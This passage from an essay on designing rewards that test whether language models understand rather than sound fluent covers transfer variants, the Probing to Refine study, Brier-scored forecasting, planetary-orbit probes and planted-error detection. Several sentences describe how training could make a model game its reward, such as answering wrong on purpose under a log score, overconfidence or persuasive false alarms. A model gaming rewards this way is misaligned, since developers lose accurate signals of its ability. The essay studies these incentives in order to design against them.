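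In the disease problem, the choice of variants determines which bad habits lose reward. The table compares the right answers with those from three habits: copying the false-alarm rate, copying the detection rate, and putting the numbers into Bayes' rule without reading the question closely. In the last variant, the laboratory has swapped its labels, so it prints "positive" for everyone whose test was negative. Out of 1,000 people, one who is ill and about 901 who are healthy would get this "positive" result.

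| Version | Right answer | Copies false-alarm rate | Copies detection rate | Applies formula unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Disease affects 10% | 53% | 9% | 90% | 53% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 48% | 1% | 90% | 48% |
| Labels swapped | 0.1% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Reward from the three variants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Changing a percentage is enough to reveal that a model copied the false-alarm rate, but only swapping the labels reveals that it applied the formula without reading them. Barnett and Ceci's dimensions are useful here because they help a developer vary problems in different ways. A developer who just asks for "more variants" may get a thousand that all differ from the original in the same way.

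Variants also stop being unfamiliar once a model has trained on enough of them. If a template always swaps the labels, the model can learn to look for swapped labels, so a developer has to keep whole types of change out of training and use them only for testing. Even then, a high score doesn't prove transfer, since 8% of Gick and Holyoak's students solved the radiation problem without a story. The developer also has to measure how much the score rises after training on the original problem.

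### *Probing to Refine*

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing to Refine*, use questions about a problem to train small models. They study distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They argue that a small model trained this way tends to pick up surface patterns. For example, it may learn to solve 5 − 2 = 3 but fail to work back from 3 to 5.

First, the larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, uses ten kinds of template to write and answer probes for each training question. Probes are new questions about the reasoning. For example, the original question might be whether "All passengers and crew survived the crash" implies that no children died. One probe is what would change if "most" of them had survived, and another is what logical steps lead from the premise to the conclusion.

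Tan and colleagues then apply two filters. The first keeps a probe only if the larger model still answers the original question correctly after reading the probe and its own answer to it. This removes probes that confuse the model, but a wrong answer to a probe can get through if the model still answers the original question correctly. The second filter discards questions whose probes are too easy or too hard for the small model.

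Next, the small model learns to imitate the larger model's answers to the remaining probes. Only after this does the reward stage begin. The small model answers a series of randomly chosen probes, five for example, and then the original question. In other runs it answers fewer probes first. Let $P_{\text{full}}$ and $P_{\text{partial}}$ be the shares of right final answers after the long and short series. The reward for a run with the long series is

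$$R=\begin{cases}1+\delta & \text{if the final answer is right and } P_{\text{full}}>\nu P_{\text{partial}}\\ 1 & \text{if the final answer is right but the bonus condition fails}\\ 0 & \text{if the final answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a bonus and $\nu$, which is at least 1, sets how much better the long series must do. Throughout this stage the small model also continues to imitate the larger model's answers to the probes. Once training is over, it answers questions directly, with no probes.

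The reward therefore depends on whether the model answers the original question correctly after the probes, not on whether it answers the probes correctly. This is almost the reverse of rewarding success on hidden variants. A model could write nonsense in response to every probe and still earn the full reward, although the imitation training would discourage this. The bonus is closer to Bransford and Schwartz's idea, because it depends on whether more probing leads to better answers. But a model that always got the original question right would never earn the bonus, because a long series of probes could not lead to better answers than a short one.

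It is also unclear whether the bonus has any effect. If a group contains only long runs, every right answer in it gets the same bonus, and standard normalisation within the group cancels the bonus out. In the earlier example of two right answers out of eight, each right answer had an advantage of about +1.73. A bonus of 0.5 raises both the average and the standard deviation by half, so the advantage is still about +1.73.

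Tan and colleagues nevertheless credit the bonus with a crucial boost in accuracy. But when they removed the bonus for comparison, they also split the series of probes into separate training examples, so the series itself may explain the gain. For Gemma-7B, the weaker of their two small models, most of the gain came from one of eight question sets. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 65.3% on GSM8K and by an average of about two points on the other seven.

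Training with the full method raised Gemma-7B's average accuracy across the eight sets from 46.8% to 67.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.0% to 82.5%. The headline improvement of 6.02 points over the best earlier methods is Gemma's lead over RevThink, which trains models on reversed questions. A stronger method in the same table, on-policy distillation, reached 65.4% for Gemma and 81.6% for Qwen, which the full method beat by 1.8 and 0.9 points.

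The better evidence of transfer comes from four question sets that Tan and colleagues kept out of training, each similar to a set the models had trained on.

| Held-out set | Related training set | Qwen: before / RevThink / full method | Gemma: before / RevThink / full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | StrategyQA | 71.3 / 77.1 / 80.3 | 53.2 / 61.9 / 66.2 |
| OpenbookQA | ARC-Challenge (science questions, not Chollet's puzzles) | 77.8 / 82.9 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 77.2 / 80.7 |
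| e-SNLI | ANLI | 69.3 / 73.9 / 78.4 | 52.3 / 58.3 / 63.2 |
| GSM8K-Reversal | GSM8K | 75.1 / 82.4 / 86.2 | 17.4 / 30.1 / 34.9 |

The full method beat RevThink every time, by three to five points. The table leaves out on-policy distillation, the method's closest rival, so it doesn't show whether the method transfers better than that. The new problems are also fairly similar to the earlier ones. ANLI and e-SNLI both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the probes already included questions that require running a calculation backwards, much as GSM8K-Reversal does.

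Tan and colleagues also tried rewarding right answers without any imitation training first, and both models collapsed. The collapse is weak evidence against simple verifiable rewards. Qwen scored 10.2% on StrategyQA, where guessing would have scored about 50% because the questions have yes-or-no answers. A score that low suggests the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form, not that it had learned to reason badly.

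*Probing to Refine* supports the claim that training on varied questions about a problem helps small models with related problems. It does not test a reward for transfer itself. A developer could come closer to such a test by scoring the probes that have checkable answers and keeping some of the ten kinds of probe out of training.

### When transfer fails

A model that fails on a variant may still have learned the idea it was supposed to transfer. Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the fortress story but didn't think to use it. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, likewise distinguishes students who don't recognise that their knowledge applies from those who do but struggle to apply it. Other students never learned the idea well enough to transfer it, and Bransford and Schwartz attribute a number of reported failures of transfer to this.

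A tester can separate these cases by adding help in stages. Suppose a model solves the disease problem but accepts the prosecutor's figure. If it corrects the figure when told that the disease problem is relevant, it had missed the cue. If it also needs to be told how many other people could have left the trace, it lacked a fact. If it still fails with both hints, it probably can't apply the idea outside medicine. Saxena and colleagues gave this kind of help with their reminders about characters' beliefs.

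The objection is a good reason not to treat a single failure as proof of misunderstanding, but a weaker reason to leave noticing the similarity between problems out of the reward. A user who repeats the prosecutor's argument to a model won't add a hint that it resembles a disease test, so a model that needs the hint will be less useful than one that doesn't. A developer could give partial credit, with a reward of 1 for success without help and 0.5 for success after a hint.

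Rewarding a model for noticing analogies could also teach it to find them where there are none, as the students did who spread the rays over time. Some of the variants should therefore look like the disease problem but need a different method. For example, a question might say that a disease affects 1% of the population, that a test catches 90% of cases, and that a clinic followed up everyone who tested positive there and found that 30% were ill. The best estimate for the next similar patient who tests positive is 30%, and a model that uses Bayes' rule instead has applied a learned method to a problem that doesn't call for it.

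## Prediction: being right about cases not yet seen

The clinic in the last example followed up its positive patients to learn how often they were ill. A test of prediction uses the same kind of evidence, but the learner has to commit to an answer before the outcome is known. Suppose a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease is about to adopt the diagnostic test. The plain explanation implies that about 53% of patients who test positive will be ill. The polished one implies 90%, because it ignores how common the disease is. If 171 patients test positive, the forecasts are 90 and 154 ill patients, respectively. The polished explanation's numbered steps and technical terms have no effect on how many are actually ill.

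The grader of a prediction doesn't have to understand the subject either. A gynaecologist who believed the polished explanation would still have to mark it wrong after counting the patients. Whoever writes the key for a transfer question, by contrast, has to know the right answer.

Wording matters again when predictions are vague. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the ideas a research community would pursue, and another language model judged whether later papers matched. Qwen2.5, a small older model, beat GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and the researchers could not determine how much of its lead came from that. A broad enough forecast will match something, so a prediction has to be specific to count as evidence.

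### Predict, observe, explain

White and Gunstone describe a classroom version of this test in *Probing Understanding* (1992). In the steps Joyce (2006) gives in *Predict, Observe, Explain (POE)*, the teacher first announces a demonstration, such as putting an upside-down jar over a lighted candle. Each student writes down what they expect to see and why. They watch, write down what they saw, and then amend their explanation to fit it. According to Joyce, students who haven't made a prediction may not observe carefully, and the teacher can learn students' theories from the reasons they give for their predictions.

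In an example from ASCD's *Predicting Student Misconceptions in Science*, a teacher asks how a planet's orbital speed changes with its distance from the sun. Students answer, draw a graph to explain their reasoning, and later compare it with data. The outer planets are slower. Neptune moves at about 5 km per second and Earth at about 30. A student who pictures the solar system as a spinning disc, whose rim moves fastest, will predict the opposite.

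Joyce warns that if every demonstration has a surprising result, students start looking for the trick. A model in training could likewise learn to raise its score by rejecting the obvious answer, so some of the questions it is rewarded on should have unsurprising outcomes.

In *Classroom demonstrations*, Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004) measured how predicting affects learning. A Harvard physics course with 133 students included seven demonstrations over a semester. Different groups saw each demonstration in different ways, and some students missed it. On a final test, students read descriptions of the same situations and had to say what would happen and why.

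| What students did | Right outcome | Fully right explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the demonstration | 61% | 22% | none |
| Watched and heard an explanation | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Also predicted the outcome first | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Also discussed it with other students | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who only watched could explain the physics no better than students who had seen nothing, while those who spent two minutes predicting the outcome did modestly better. The table also shows that students got the outcome right much more often than the explanation. The graders were strict about explanations, but the outcomes were also easy to guess. One demonstration showed which of two balls would knock over a bowling pin, and a student can pick the right ball for the wrong reason. So one right prediction is weak evidence of understanding when only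 a few outcomes are possible.

Teachers deal with this by asking for reasons, but someone has to read and grade those reasons. Another way is to ask for probabilities on many cases and score them.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the mean of $(o_i - p_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the forecast probability for question $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

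Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages out at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who claims to be certain of rain loses nothing when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.30. In general, if the true chance is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

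The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The other term is zero only when $p=q$, so the best policy is to report the true chance. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. For example, if the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the honest forecaster would lose 0.42 on average and the falsely certain one only 0.30, so rewarding a smaller difference would encourage overconfidence.

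For the disease problem, the forecast is the chance that the next patient who tests positive is ill. The expected losses are:

| Forecaster | 1% of patients ill | 10% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, and reports 9% or 53% | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Follows the polished explanation and reports 90% | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Always reports 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the second hospital, the right answer happens to be close to 50%, so someone who knows nothing and always reports 50% does as well as someone who understands Bayes' rule. A developer therefore needs cases where the right answer is far from an ignorant guess.

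Single outcomes are also noisy. If the next positive patient at the second hospital is ill, the 90% forecast has a loss of 0.01 and the 53% forecast a loss of 0.22. The worse forecaster scores better on more than half of these patients, so it takes many patients to tell which forecaster is better.

### Rewards for forecasts

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether the United States would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before March 1, 2026. For that question, the model had only articles from January 15 or earlier. It reasoned and then gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, which depends only on the probability and the outcome.

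On 965 new questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. About 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have scored about 0.204. Training thus more than doubled the model's lead over that forecaster. Turtel and colleagues also tried four other strictly proper scoring rules. The five models' average answer length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens, and the one with the longest answers had the worst Brier score. That comparison rests on one training run per rule, but it gives no sign that longer answers came with better forecasts.

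Group Relative Policy Optimization needs a change when it is used with forecasting rewards, because it normally divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. For example, an event might have a true chance of 70%, and a group might contain two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. The 0.8 forecast scores better by 0.05 if the event happens, and the 0.7 forecast scores better by 0.15 if it doesn't. On average 0.7 scores better, because 0.3 × 0.15 is more than 0.7 × 0.05. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap. The 0.8 forecast then has the higher average advantage, because it scores better 70% of the time, and the model learns to be overconfident. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *AlphaBet*, and both they and Turtel and colleagues leave the division out.

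Ye and colleagues also trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for its own evidence in a news archive that stopped at the forecast date. On later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, summed over each event's possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626, while equal probabilities would have scored 0.771. They gave the evidence one model had found to another and showed that the gain came partly from better searching and partly from better use of the results, so a model may forecast better just because it searches better.

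News events can take months to resolve. A quicker method is to ask questions with known answers and have the model forecast whether its own answer is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT use the reward

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. A confident right answer earns 1, a confident wrong answer earns −1, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports $q=p$, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. The model therefore gains both by finding the likeliest answer and by being honest about it.

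*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of scoring rule matters here. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no limit, so a model could do better by being wrong on purpose. Under it, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

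Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training, which rewards right answers, made models' confidence less accurate. Training with their alternative reward made it more accurate without reducing correct answers, including on kinds of question not used in training. This directly counters the confident tone that reward models score highly. Accurate confidence doesn't establish understanding, because a model can correctly report low confidence on questions it mostly gets wrong.

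A forecaster that always reports the base rate, the overall share of hypotheses that are true, is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often hypotheses turn out to be true. But it can't tell one hypothesis from another. Hinks (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models series of real results from biology and asked how likely a hypothesis was. Before any special training, both open and frontier models had Brier scores about as good as that forecaster's. A forecasting reward should therefore be based on how much a model improves on the base rate.

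### Does the explanation improve the forecast?

These rewards score forecasts and leave explanations alone. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, score the explanation by how much it improves a forecast. A language model explains why a planned change to an experiment should affect the result. In separate sessions, the same model then forecasts the result with and without the explanation. The credit is

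$$G = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

where each $L$ is the average error of the forecasts. A fluent explanation that contains no useful information should earn nothing. (A related test asks whether a model's explanation helps others predict the model's own answers.)

In 72 experiments on programs that predict whether molecules are toxic, the forecaster's average error was 0.0206 without an explanation, 0.0204 with one, and 0.0202 with an explanation taken from another run of the same planned change. When the forecaster repeated a forecast, the two versions differed by 64.5% less with the explanation than without it. The explanations therefore made the forecaster more consistent but not detectably more accurate. Similarly, the fluent lecture made Carpenter's students more confident but did not improve their test results.

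A good explanation can improve such forecasts. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote out a mechanism they knew to be correct, and the error fell by 2.6 percentage points. The weakness therefore seems to lie at least partly in the explanations. Ning and colleagues did not use the credit to train a model, but it would be a natural reward for explanations because nobody has to judge how well they read.

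### Kepler without Newton

Accurate prediction can hide a lack of understanding. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to objects other than planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

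They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict where the planets would be next. It had 109 million parameters and saw only lists of positions. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

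Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. It did badly, even for our own solar system. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. For a planet and sun with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, Newton's law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, including

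$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

In the formula on the left, force doesn't depend on distance. These formulas don't show that the model had learned these laws, because a formula-finding program will produce nonsense from any sufficiently bad predictions. But the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true masses and positions.

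The task was arguably unfair, because a small planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so positions alone don't reveal how strong the force on it is. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two force values from each test system, so that only distance varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. The result was still a wrong law, $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$.

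Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a smaller version of the test, and most of their results were poor. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since appeared.

### The inductive bias probe

Failing to predict one quantity might be bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of rule a learning system tends to infer when it has only a little data. Someone who understands gravity and sees a few numbers that depend on a planet's mass and distance will look for a rule involving mass and distance. The probe tests whether a model does the same:

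1. Choose the facts that fix what happens next, called the state. For a planet and its sun, these are their masses, relative position and relative velocity.
2. Invent many small sets of data in which the answer depends only on the state. For the planets, there were 100 sets of 100 examples, each with its own random rule.
3. Train a separate copy of the model briefly on each set.
4. Have every copy predict answers for new cases.
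5. Check whether cases with similar states get similar answers from the copies, and cases with different states get different answers. For comparison, do the same with a system that has direct access to the state.

There is no single right answer for the new cases, because many rules can fit a small set of data. The probe therefore tests only whether the model's guesses depend on the underlying state. The planet model failed this test, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

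The probe also gave a poor result for models trained on the board game Othello, even though their moves were legal over 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed for the next move. This complicates the evidence from Othello-GPT, where researchers could read the whole board from a model's internal activity. A model can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new.

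Although the probe showed that the model didn't fully grasp the board, what the model learned from predicting moves still transferred to a new task, saying which player had more discs. A transformer trained on this task from scratch was right 75.4% of the time, and one that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time.

### Getting to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the planet model's failure to how its designers set it up. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only partly, and its internal representations of the tokens matched the real coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A model that represents positions poorly can't measure distances well, so it can't work out a force that depends on distance.

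Liu and colleagues therefore gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This caused small errors to build up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. To fix this, they added random noise to the positions during training, and the model learned to correct for it. They then varied how many past positions the model could see.

| | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well internal activity encodes the ellipse ($R^2$) | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
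| How well it encodes the force ($R^2$) | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the model could fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would. With only two, it didn't have enough of the curve. But if the time step $\Delta t$ is short, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is the current position and $\mathbf a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. The two positions supply everything except the acceleration, so the model had to learn to calculate it.

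This shows that transformers can learn to represent the force from positions alone, but it does not refute Vafa and colleagues. The simulation had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues read the force from the model's internal activity and did not test whether the model would use it on a new task. They also knew in advance that Newton's law needs only two positions, a hint that a researcher studying an unknown law would not have.

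The most important result for reward design is that the model with 100 positions predicted planets' paths more accurately. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. A reward for accurate predictions would therefore have favoured the model that was more like Kepler's.

### More of the same, or something new

Many different ideas can lead to equally good predictions about new cases that resemble past ones. For example, knowing that orbits are ellipses is enough to predict how a planet will continue along its orbit. But predicting the force on the planet, or its path after another star passes close by, requires knowing the mechanism that produces the orbit.

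The disease problem works the same way. At a hospital where 1% of patients are ill, a clerk who only keeps a tally will soon see that about 9% of positive patients have the disease. The clerk's forecasts for the next thousand positive patients will have as good a Brier score as those of someone who understands Bayes' rule. But the clerk will still say 9% when the disease becomes ten times as common. The clerk also can't tell from a tally of positive patients how many of those who test negative are ill, which is about one in 900.

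A developer who rewards predictions can't rely on new cases alone, because the planet model did almost perfectly on new solar systems. Some questions should ask for a quantity the model has never had to predict, or change a condition that was constant throughout its training. Barman and colleagues recommend what-if questions like these, but here the answers come from what actually happens.

### Forecasting scientific results

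In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can reason about science can also forecast it. In May 2026, they gave six models questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 was the best of the six at identifying methods. For advances published after its training data ended, it chose the successful method from four options 79.2% of the time. When asked whether a stated result would be achieved by a given date, it was right 49.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dates it predicted were 9.5 months too late on average.

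Wu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify a plausible mechanism but not whether it will succeed. Part of their data makes this less clear. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on the yes-or-no questions even for advances from before its training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future cannot fully explain the low score. Some of the questions differ in fine detail. For example, one asks whether a type of drug will strengthen painkillers in mice without worse side effects, and an altered version asks about the drug without the strengthening effect.

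Given the same evidence, people scored 73.0% on these questions and GPT-4o scored 52.5%. This suggests the questions were answerable, but the comparison covered only 100 advances in AI, participants may have partly remembered some of them, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Newer models do better on a narrower kind of forecast. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (October 2026) showed models a program, its score on a task and a proposed change, and asked what the new score would be. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. Predicting the size of the change was harder, with an $R^2$ of 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ also varied by task, from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

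Bansal and colleagues say that all the models underestimated large changes, but an unsure forecaster should predict changes smaller than the largest ones that occur. Their figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the real change averaged about 80% of that size, so its predicted changes were, if anything, slightly too large.

These results don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, because the questions are so different. Whether a result will appear in a journal by December depends on who is working on it and how long reviewers take, as well as on the science. The effect of a specified change to a program depends much more on how the program works, so predicting it correctly is better evidence of understanding.

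### Understanding without accurate prediction

Someone can also understand a subject well and still predict it badly. A physicist who understands coin tosses perfectly will have a Brier score of 0.25 on them, the same as someone who answers 50% to every question. This score comes from the $q(1-q)$ term in the expected loss, which better understanding can't reduce.

In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every day, an error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another ten days. Even a forecaster with exactly the right equations could therefore do no better after three weeks than one who reports the seasonal average. The planet model that had learned to calculate forces had a mild form of this problem because noise in its two positions made its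 long forecasts worse than those of the model that fitted ellipses.

One solution is to measure a forecaster against the best achievable score. *TasteVal* (2026), which also has models predict the results of machine-learning experiments, estimates how much of the error is irreducible and finds that models have closed half the gap between a simple forecast that repeats the last score and that limit. The same absolute error might be excellent in one field and poor in another, so a reward that didn't adjust for this would push a model towards easy subjects when it could choose its own questions.

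A developer can also choose questions whose answers follow from the mechanism. Nobody can predict exactly where a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) will be after a minute of wild swinging. But someone who understands it can predict that it will never swing higher than its starting energy allows, and that two double pendulums released from almost the same position will soon be moving quite differently.

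## Detecting errors

Fluency helps less in a test of error detection than in one of explanation. The work the learner checks reads well whether it is right or wrong, so its style is no help in finding errors, and the learner's answer can be as short as a step number.

Take this solution to the disease problem:

> (1) Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease. (2) The test is positive for nine of those ten and for about 89 of the 990 healthy people. (3) To find the chance that someone who tests positive is ill, divide the number of ill people who test positive by the number of ill people, which gives 9/10. (4) A positive result therefore means a 90% chance of disease.

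The counts and arithmetic are all correct, but step 3 divides by the ten people who are ill instead of the 98 who test positive. A correct solution could have the same length, layout and vocabulary, so a reward model that relies on those features would not score it higher.

Rejecting the solution, locating the mistake, explaining the mistake and repairing the solution are separate abilities. A checker who knows that the answer is 9% can reject the solution without reading it, and can repair it by starting again. Locating the mistake requires reading the steps. Explaining the mistake reveals the most about the checker's understanding but is the hardest to grade, because someone has to read the explanation. A vague explanation such as "The solution neglects key Bayesian considerations" can sound expert even though it would fit almost any wrong answer to this kind of problem.

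### Predicting the next wrong answer

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, found a way to test an explanation of an error without grading its wording. In one example, a pupil gets 1,345 for 328 + 917, which is 100 too high. The pupil correctly carries a 1 into the second column but then adds it again in the third, as a child who counts carries on their fingers might if they forgot to bend the finger back. If this explanation is right, the pupil will get 700 for 201 + 399.

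Brown and colleagues broke addition and subtraction down into small procedures and wrote faulty versions of many of them. Their program could swap in a faulty version and calculate the wrong answers a pupil with that fault would give. For 15,300 − 9,522, it produced more than 20 different answers. One of them, 14,222, comes from always subtracting the smaller digit in a column from the larger.

A wrong answer can have several explanations. A pupil called Max never borrows when he subtracts. He takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he gets 253 for 437 − 284. His teacher tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 after borrowing, which would also give 253. The problem 62 − 38 would separate the two explanations, because forgetting the 1 gives 34 and Max's rule gives 36.

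In a game called BUGGY, the program played a pupil with a hidden fault. Players set it problems, described the fault once they thought they had found it, and were then judged only on whether they could answer five new problems as the pupil would. One team saw that the pupil got 13 for 17 + 5 and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit into the wrong column. This fitted all three examples they had seen, but the pupil was really adding up all the digits, so it would answer 15 for 21 + 39, where the team's rule gives 51.

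Many players found faults hard to put into words. One wrote "Random errors in carryover" about a pupil who consistently carried only when the next column of the top number was blank. A test based on predictions removes the need to judge such descriptions, but it can't distinguish two faults that always produce the same answers.

A developer could test explanations of the disease solution in the same way. A model that has located the mistake should predict that the solver would still answer 90% if the false-alarm rate rose to 30%. A model that attributes the answer to subtracting the 9% false-alarm rate from 100% and rounding would predict 70%. A program can score either prediction. Current models may have a lot to learn here, since *MalruleLib* found them much worse at predicting a student's wrong answers than at solving the problems.

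Brown and colleagues also tested 24 student teachers before and after they played BUGGY for about an hour and a half. In seven of the ten test items, one faulty rule explained all the pupil's answers, and the student teachers found a rule that fitted in 33% of these before playing and 45% afterwards. The errors in the other three items were random, but the student teachers reported a pattern in 68% of those they attempted before playing and 65% afterwards. There was no control group, so practice at the test may explain the improvement. The random items were still essential, because without them the test would not have penalised players for seeing patterns everywhere.

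### Learning from mistakes

Teachers also use flawed solutions, known as erroneous examples. Große and Renkl (2007) tried them with probability problems and found that they helped students who already knew the subject fairly well, while weaker students needed someone to mark the errors. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) found that children who compared right and wrong answers about decimals learned more than children who compared only right answers.

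*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes a study by McLaren and colleagues in which pupils who explained and corrected wrong answers to decimal problems did better on a delayed test than pupils who solved the problems themselves. McLaren's team based the wrong answers on known misconceptions, such as the belief that 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits.

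The average benefit of erroneous examples is small. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 results from 42 papers and found an effect of 0.136 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The examples worked better when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. Rewarding a model only for saying that something is wrong may therefore teach it less than also rewarding it for saying what is wrong.

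### Planting errors to make a reward

To reward error detection, a developer needs solutions whose errors are already known. One way to get them is to take a correct solution, make one step wrong, and record which one. The model then marks a step as wrong or marks the whole solution as correct, and a program checks the answer against the record.

Some of the solutions have to stay correct. If 80% contain an error, a model that always answers "error" is right 80% of the time without distinguishing anything. A useful checker can even score lower. If it flags 70% of the flawed solutions and passes 90% of the sound ones, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 74%. Balanced accuracy corrects this by giving both kinds of solution equal weight:

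$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\left(\text{share of flawed solutions flagged}+\text{share of sound solutions passed}\right)$$

The useful checker now scores 80%, and the model that always answers "error" scores 50%.

A developer might try to build this into the reward by giving a larger reward for right answers about sound solutions, which are rarer. Under standard Group Relative Policy Optimization, the increase would have no effect. All the answers in a group concern the same solution, so normalisation cancels the increase, as it can cancel the bonus in *Probing to Refine*. It is simpler to make half of the training solutions sound.

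Rewarding a model only for naming the exact step that contains an error can also teach it not to report errors it suspects. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a solution is flawed but would pick the right step in only half of the flawed cases. Naming a step then earns the reward 30% of the time, while answering "no error" earns it 40% of the time. Giving half credit for flagging a flawed solution but naming the wrong step would raise the expected reward for naming a step to 45% of full credit.

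High balanced accuracy can also hide many false alarms. A checker that flags 90% of flawed solutions and 9% of sound ones has a balanced accuracy of 90.5%. If only 1% of the solutions it checks are flawed, about 91% of its flags are false alarms, as in the disease problem. Over-flagging also affects how benchmarks are built. According to *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), automated auditors flagged too many textbook problems, so no automated check could decide a case alone. An expert chose whether to repair, regenerate or remove each suspect item.

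### What models can find

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early attempt to train a model on planted errors. Contractors put bugs into programs that a model had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Human raters then compared other critiques, and a reward model learned from their judgements. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Because its reward still depended on human judgements of written critiques, it could be rewarded for a persuasive false alarm.

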